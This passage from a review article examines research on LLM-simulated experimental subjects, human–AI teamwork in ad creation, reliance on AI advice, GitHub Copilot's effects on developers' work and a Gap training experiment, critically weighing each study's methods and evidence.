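The calibrated mix gave people's choices 1.54 times the probability that uncalibrated GPT-4o did, but only 1.22 times the probability that a uniform guess would, with every number equally likely. Uncalibrated GPT-4o must therefore have done worse than the uniform guess, at about 0.79 times its probability (1.22 ÷ 1.54). Much of the gain from calibration came from correcting the model's overconfidence in a few answers.

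The gain was also smaller in a different kind of game. When 494 people chose how to share money among three players, calibration on the dictator games reduced the average error from 26 percentage points to 21. Personas based on swimming ability, taxidermy and fondness for a television comedy did not reduce the error.

### Objections and replies

LLMs were almost certainly trained on accounts of the classic experiments, so a successful simulation might be little more than recall. Horton and colleagues reply that models without personas did badly on the dictator games, even though the originals were almost certainly in the training data. Recall is an even less likely explanation for Manning and Horton's results, since nearly all their games were new. The objection applies more strongly to the shovel experiment, where GPT-4 needed only the usual stereotypes about socialists and libertarians.

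Another problem comes from what a prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 supermarket products at 11 different prices. When they raised a product's price, the model also filled in higher prices for competing products and for the shopper's last purchase, which an experiment on price should hold constant. Simulated demand rose with price before it fell, whereas demand in a survey of about 1,000 people fell steadily as the price went up.

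Adding the missing details can create new problems. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival drink, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the rival, as if only price mattered. Telling the model that the price had been set at random worked better. It cut GPT-4o mini's average error from 53 percentage points to 40 and helped every other model they tried, though sometimes by only 1 per cent. Training the model further on the human survey reduced the error much more, to 11 points on types of product left out of the training.

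Horton and colleagues accept that models fill in missing details, and think this may be why stating the typical wage changed their hiring results. But they argue that people do this too, which makes it a question of how far any experiment's findings apply elsewhere. This is only a partial answer, because Gui and Toubia's human participants also had to guess at whatever the question left out, and they still bought less as prices rose.

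Researchers can also try many prompts and report the one that gives the result they want. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) used LLMs to label texts for studies in finance and politics, and found that changing the model or the wording of the prompt could reverse the sign of an estimate. Horton and colleagues recommend testing many versions of each prompt and publishing all the code. Published code lets others vary the prompt, but it may not reveal which prompts the researchers discarded. Manning and Horton address this problem better by registering their prompts and weights before collecting the new human data.

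### Why simulations still need people

Tests by researchers outside the IDE have had mixed results, and Gui and Toubia describe two of the larger ones. In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 nationally representative US studies. The predicted and actual effects correlated closely (0.85), but the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. In 2025 Toubia and colleagues simulated 11 behavioural economics experiments and predicted individual answers well, but reproduced only about half of the effects found in people. A model can predict individual answers well and still miss these effects if it reflects what people usually answer but not how a change in the situation would alter their answers, which is what experiments are designed to measure.

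*Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of problems in causal inference, lists how well simulated experiments perform in realistic settings as an open question. Without human data, a researcher cannot tell whether a new simulation has succeeded or failed.

For this reason, Ludwig and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to measure human behaviour with simulated subjects must also question some real ones. The researcher puts a random sample of the questions to people, finds the model's average error on those, and corrects the rest:

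corrected average = simulated average on all questions + average of (human answer − simulated answer) on the questions people also answered

Suppose that simulated subjects approve of price rises 60 per cent of the time, and that on the sampled questions they approve 10 percentage points more often than people do. The corrected figure is 50 per cent. The simulation is still useful because the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human answers alone. Ludwig and colleagues showed this with text classification. Human labels for 250 of 5,000 bills in the US Congress were enough to remove the bias from LLM labels, and combining the two gave more precise results than the human labels alone.

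Horton and colleagues see simulation mainly as a way to explore questions for which no human data exist yet, as in their experiment on risk. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones, with the reverse pattern for losses. Economists usually explain this by how people feel about risk. In 2024 Ryan Oprea found the same pattern in a task with no risk, where participants valued a set of boxes and received the average of their contents. He concluded that the pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Critics replied that participants had mistaken the task for a lottery.

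Horton and colleagues gave five models both tasks, with personas ranging from "very bad at math" to "a mathematical genius". The three more capable models mostly gave the mathematically correct value when playing a genius, but showed the human pattern when told they were very bad at maths, whether or not the task involved risk. This favours Oprea's explanation and suggests an experiment on people who differ in how well they calculate. However, the models may only have been imitating how people who are bad at maths appear in text, and Horton and colleagues say that settling the dispute will take data from real people.

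## Experiments and field data on people working with AI

### Pairing people with an AI or another person

In their first experiment, Ju and Aral studied what changes when a person's teammate is an AI instead of another person. In October 2024 they recruited people across the US and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. In the latest version of the paper, they analyse 2,234 participants, of whom 1,258 were randomly assigned to an AI teammate and 976 to a human one.

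Teammates shared a chat window and a live workspace. Every ten seconds the software prompted the AI, which could send a message, edit any of the text, choose a picture, generate a new one with the image model Dall-E 3, or wait. It could do everything a human teammate could except submit the finished ad. Participants were not told whether their teammate was a human or an AI until the end, but 94.5 per cent of those with an AI had worked it out.

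People with an AI teammate sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human one and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Their messages contained more instructions and planning, and less small talk and reassurance.

People working with an AI also submitted 50 per cent more ads each than people working with another person, about 5.8 compared with 3.9. But the figure for human pairs divides their output between two people, who together made about 7.6 ads, more than one person and an AI. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI made anyone faster. Someone working alone, with no partner to agree with, might also have made more than 3.9 ads. The result is more useful to an employer choosing between a second worker and an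 AI than to one deciding whether to give AI to its existing workers.

A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 lower for images, and raters were equally likely to say they would click on either kind. Some of the gain in text may come from leaving fewer fields blank, since raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and people with an AI were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each text field.

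Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well on clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report. Ju and Aral nonetheless estimate that AI raised the click rate by about 1 per cent by improving the text. That would be one or two more clicks per 100,000 views, when the average ad got about 140. The estimate assumes that better text caused the extra clicks, but they did not assign text quality at random.

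### AI personalities

Ju and Aral's personality study used the 1,258 people with AI teammates and the 7,266 ads they made. Prompts set each AI high or low on five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with each trait randomized separately, giving 32 possible personalities. The prompts changed the AI's behaviour only slightly. High and low versions differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations on measures of the AI's language, such as how often it asked permission.

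Ju and Aral estimate that pairing an extraverted person with a conscientious AI lowered ad quality by 0.39 standard deviations, the largest drop of any combination. Quality also fell when conscientious people worked with an agreeable AI (by 0.29) and when neurotic people worked with a conscientious one (by 0.26). Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted AI, and open people wrote better text with a conscientious one. In the chat logs of the three worst pairings, the AI questioned its teammate slightly less and took direction slightly more, so the personality prompts may have done harm by making the AI too compliant.

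For most people, the effects are smaller than these figures. The figure of 0.39 compares people with the highest and lowest possible extraversion scores, 1 and 0, but participants' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.20. Between two people whose scores differ by that much, the effect of a conscientious AI on ad quality differs by about 0.08 standard deviations (0.39 × 0.20).

The three largest effects are unlikely to be due to luck, even with 25 pairings tested, because their corrected p-values are 0.002 or lower. Seven other pairings affected at least one measure of quality, five of them only at the 5 per cent level, and no pairing had a clear effect on how participants rated the teamwork. The harder problem is that no simple rule explains the pattern, since neither similar nor different personalities always worked well together. A firm therefore cannot use these results to predict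 good pairings for another task or model, and even for advertisements a second experiment would have to confirm them.

Claims about particular groups are weaker still. MIT Sloan's *4 new studies about agentic AI* reported that an extraverted AI helped Latin American workers and hurt East Asian ones, but the published paper treats differences by country of origin as exploratory, and everyone in the study lived in the US. At the IDE's 2026 conference, Aral said that the best AI for men was the worst for women. If that claim comes from ranking all 32 personalities, it relies on only about 20 men and 20 women per personality, so the result could easily be due to chance.

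### Work that becomes more alike

Ads made with AI were more alike than those made by two people. Ju and Aral used a language model to turn each ad's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each ad was from its group's average. The effect was stronger when people left more of the writing to the AI. This matters to a firm that wants many different ideas to choose from, even if each ad is better written.

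Ju and Aral write that teams whose messages stuck to the task "displayed no diversity collapse", but their regression does not support this. The share of task-related messages had no detectable relationship with how typical an ad was, which would also be true if focused and chatty teams both produced ads that were too similar.

Ju and Aral (2026) describe Pairit, the software they built for these experiments. A researcher writes one file that specifies who works with whom, what the AI can do and when it acts. The software then runs the sessions and records every message and edit. Other laboratories can run the same file, which makes it easier to repeat an experiment with a newer model. Ju, Aral and colleagues have also used Pairit to study AI assistance in negotiations among 2,500 people.

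Ju and Aral followed up on sameness in a 2026 working paper, *Personality pairing mitigates diversity collapse in human–AI collaboration*. The idea is plausible because, in work by Wan and Kalman that the personality study cites, giving AIs varied personas removed the sameness that appears when everyone uses an identically prompted AI. But variety alone did not remove the problem in the advertising experiment, where the AI teammates already had 32 different personalities and their ads were still more alike than those of human pairs.

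### Getting people to question AI advice

Gosline's group studies the risk that people accept an AI's advice without thinking about it. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the group tested what it calls playbacks, in which people explain why they are following an AI's recommendation before acting on it. According to the IDE's 2026 conference report, playbacks reduced uncritical reliance and improved accuracy without adding much time. The report gives no sample size, effect size or description of how the researchers measured accuracy, so this result is much harder to assess than Ju and Aral's findings, which were published in full papers.

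In the report's opening letter, Albert Scerbo writes that people "anchor to AI recommendations 60% to 80% of the time" and do not report doing so. Anchoring means starting from a suggestion and adjusting too little. Scerbo gives no source for the figure and does not clearly credit it to Gosline's group. Even if the figure is right, it does not measure over-reliance, because following an AI 80 per cent of the time is reasonable if its advice is nearly always good. Measuring over-reliance would require knowing how often people follow the AI when it is wrong.

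Gosline also reported that people often did better when they saw the AI's answer first. This is surprising because anchoring should be strongest when people see the answer before forming their own view. Gosline attributes the result to people switching into the role of an editor and becoming more critical. A playback may work the same way, by giving people a reason to examine an answer they would otherwise accept.

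An earlier experiment with Accenture tested another form of friction, marking possible errors in an AI's output so that users would check them. Unlike the playback test, it has a published article, *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Haiwen Li, a doctoral student in Aral's group, tested a similar idea in an experiment on AI search with nearly 5,000 US adults. Colouring the passages in which the AI had low confidence made people trust and share the results less. According to the conference report, the colours also helped people discount wrong answers. This finding matters more because a warning that only lowered trust would also make people reject correct answers.

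An agreeable AI can have the opposite effect to friction. In preliminary work by Zezhen He, a postdoctoral researcher in Gosline's group, people preferred an AI that usually agreed with them but were more likely to change their decision with one that often disagreed. He suggests that an agreeable AI makes people overconfident. This fits the chat logs in the personality study, where the AIs in the worst pairings were slightly more compliant.

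### How GitHub Copilot changed developers' work

In their natural experiment, Nagle and four colleagues followed people for two years instead of 40 minutes, using records from GitHub, a website where software developers store and share code. Many of its projects are open source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes. The people who maintain these projects write code, but they also review other people's changes and answer requests for help.

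In June 2022 GitHub released Copilot, which suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. Most developers had to pay for it after a trial, but GitHub gave it free to the maintainers of highly ranked projects. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, two of the study's authors, Manuel Hoffmann and Sam Boysel, explain that they estimated Copilot's effect by comparing developers just above the cut-off for free access with developers just below it. If the cut-off were 500,000, for example, the projects ranked 499,999 and 500,001 would be almost equally good, but only the first project's maintainers would get Copilot free. Developers knew neither their rank nor the cut-off, so they could not aim for a rank that would qualify.

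This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is much more convincing than comparing people who chose to use Copilot with people who did not. However, it measures the effect only for developers near the cut-off. The full sample of 187,489 developers makes the estimate more precise, but it does not show that the most prominent maintainers, or ordinary programmers at a company, would respond the same way.

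According to Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, coding made up about 44 per cent of these developers' activity before Copilot, and project management about 37 per cent. With access to it, coding's share rose by 12.4 per cent and project management's fell by 24.9 per cent, which makes the new shares about 49 and 28 per cent. The IDE's research brief, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), gives the changes as 5.4 and 10 per cent. The two accounts are compatible if the brief's figures are percentage points, since a rise of 5.4 points from 44 is about 12 per cent.

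Copilot could have raised coding's share of activity without changing the amount of other work, but project management would then have fallen only to about 33 per cent. The larger fall suggests that developers also did less project management relative to their other work. These are shares of recorded activities, not of hours, although Eastwood describes them as time.

Collaboration with peers fell by nearly 80 per cent. The researchers think developers asked Copilot for help they would once have sought from a colleague. Some of the conversation may instead have moved to private projects, which the data do not cover. In LaMontagne's *Beyond Productivity*, Nagle warns that the loss of collaboration may have "more long-term implications than we realize", because less experienced developers learn from the people they ask for help.

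Developers whom the researchers classed as lower-ability, meaning below the median on measures such as followers, badges and time on GitHub, changed their work the most, shifting further towards coding. This matches the task studies McAfee cites, in which the least experienced workers gained most. Access to Copilot also led people to start more new projects and raised their exposure to new programming languages by nearly 22 per cent. The researchers estimate that the new languages added $1,683 a year in earning potential per developer, based on pay for jobs using those languages rather than on the developers' later earnings.

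None of these measures shows whether the code was good. If code written with AI needs more correction, that work may fall on reviewers, while the programmer who submitted the code appears to spend more time on productive coding. Two of the study's researchers also have an interest in the result, since one works at GitHub and the other at Microsoft, which developed Copilot with OpenAI.

The data end in July 2024, before coding agents were common. At that time, Copilot completed code while a person wrote the program. An agent can take on a whole task, which leaves the person to describe it, divide it up and check the result. That work looks more like project management than coding, so today's tools could reverse the shift toward coding that Nagle and colleagues found.

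### Why the comparison matters

Michelle Vaccaro, a doctoral student in Aral's group, published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone in 2024. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026). Ju and Aral also cite the meta-analysis for the finding that people with AI did better than people alone.

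Both findings can be true. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly, an AI alone 90 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. The AI has helped the doctor, but the doctor has made the AI's results worse by overruling it when it was right. A study that compares the pair with the doctor would find a gain of 15 percentage points, and one that compares the pair with the AI would find a loss of 5.

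Most of the favourable results in this section and in the task studies come from an easier comparison, between people with AI and people without it. Nagle's group compared developers who had free access to Copilot with developers who did not. Ju and Aral compared a person and an AI with two people, but did not test GPT-4o alone. It might have written equally good text and made many more ads, in which case the human contributed mainly by choosing pictures and submitting the ads.

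The kind of task explains some of the remaining difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found gains when people and AI created content together, as Ju and Aral's participants did. Results have been worse when people must decide whether to trust an AI's judgement. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports an account by Alex Moehring, an IDE digital fellow, of disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. People making these decisions need to know when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. A playback can help only if they can tell a good reason from a bad one.

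As models improve, human-AI pairs could look worse compared with AI alone, even while people get more from the tools. That comparison is most relevant when a firm could let the AI work unsupervised. When a person must take responsibility for the result, the practical question is whether they do better with AI than without it.

### Teaching people how to collaborate

If people and AI often work badly together, training might help. Farach and colleagues tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers all work for Microsoft, and the experiment was not an IDE project. All the participants had Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the study compares ways of using AI rather than measuring the effect of having it.

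Employees first worked in pairs to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. Plans written under this protocol scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for plans from the pairs who could choose how to work. About 27 per cent of the pairs assigned to the protocol produced no plan, compared with 4 per cent of the other pairs.

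Much of the trouble with the protocol was practical. Of the 62 pairs who wrote a plan under it and reported how they had worked, 23 never managed to meet. Pairs who followed it as intended still averaged only 12.5. The AI model that graded the plans gave longer ones higher scores, which accounts for about a third of the difference. All the pairs using the protocol worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, so tiredness or technical problems later in the day may explain some of the rest.

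In the second task, employees worked alone on a response to concerns about AI. Those who had used the protocol received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", while the others learned Copilot's features. The first group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the second 17.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Farach and colleagues also report that 77 per cent of the documents from the first group got full marks, compared with 62 per cent from the second. But they chose that measure after seeing how many documents had got full marks, and more than half of the first group submitted nothing. When everyone assigned to each group is counted, 67 of 194 people in the first group got full marks, compared with 76 of 194 in the second.

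The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that this training helped, and some evidence that a compulsory procedure can be harmful. This is compatible with Gosline's result, because explaining a decision takes one person a moment, while the Gap protocol required two people to meet, talk and produce a usable transcript within half an hour.
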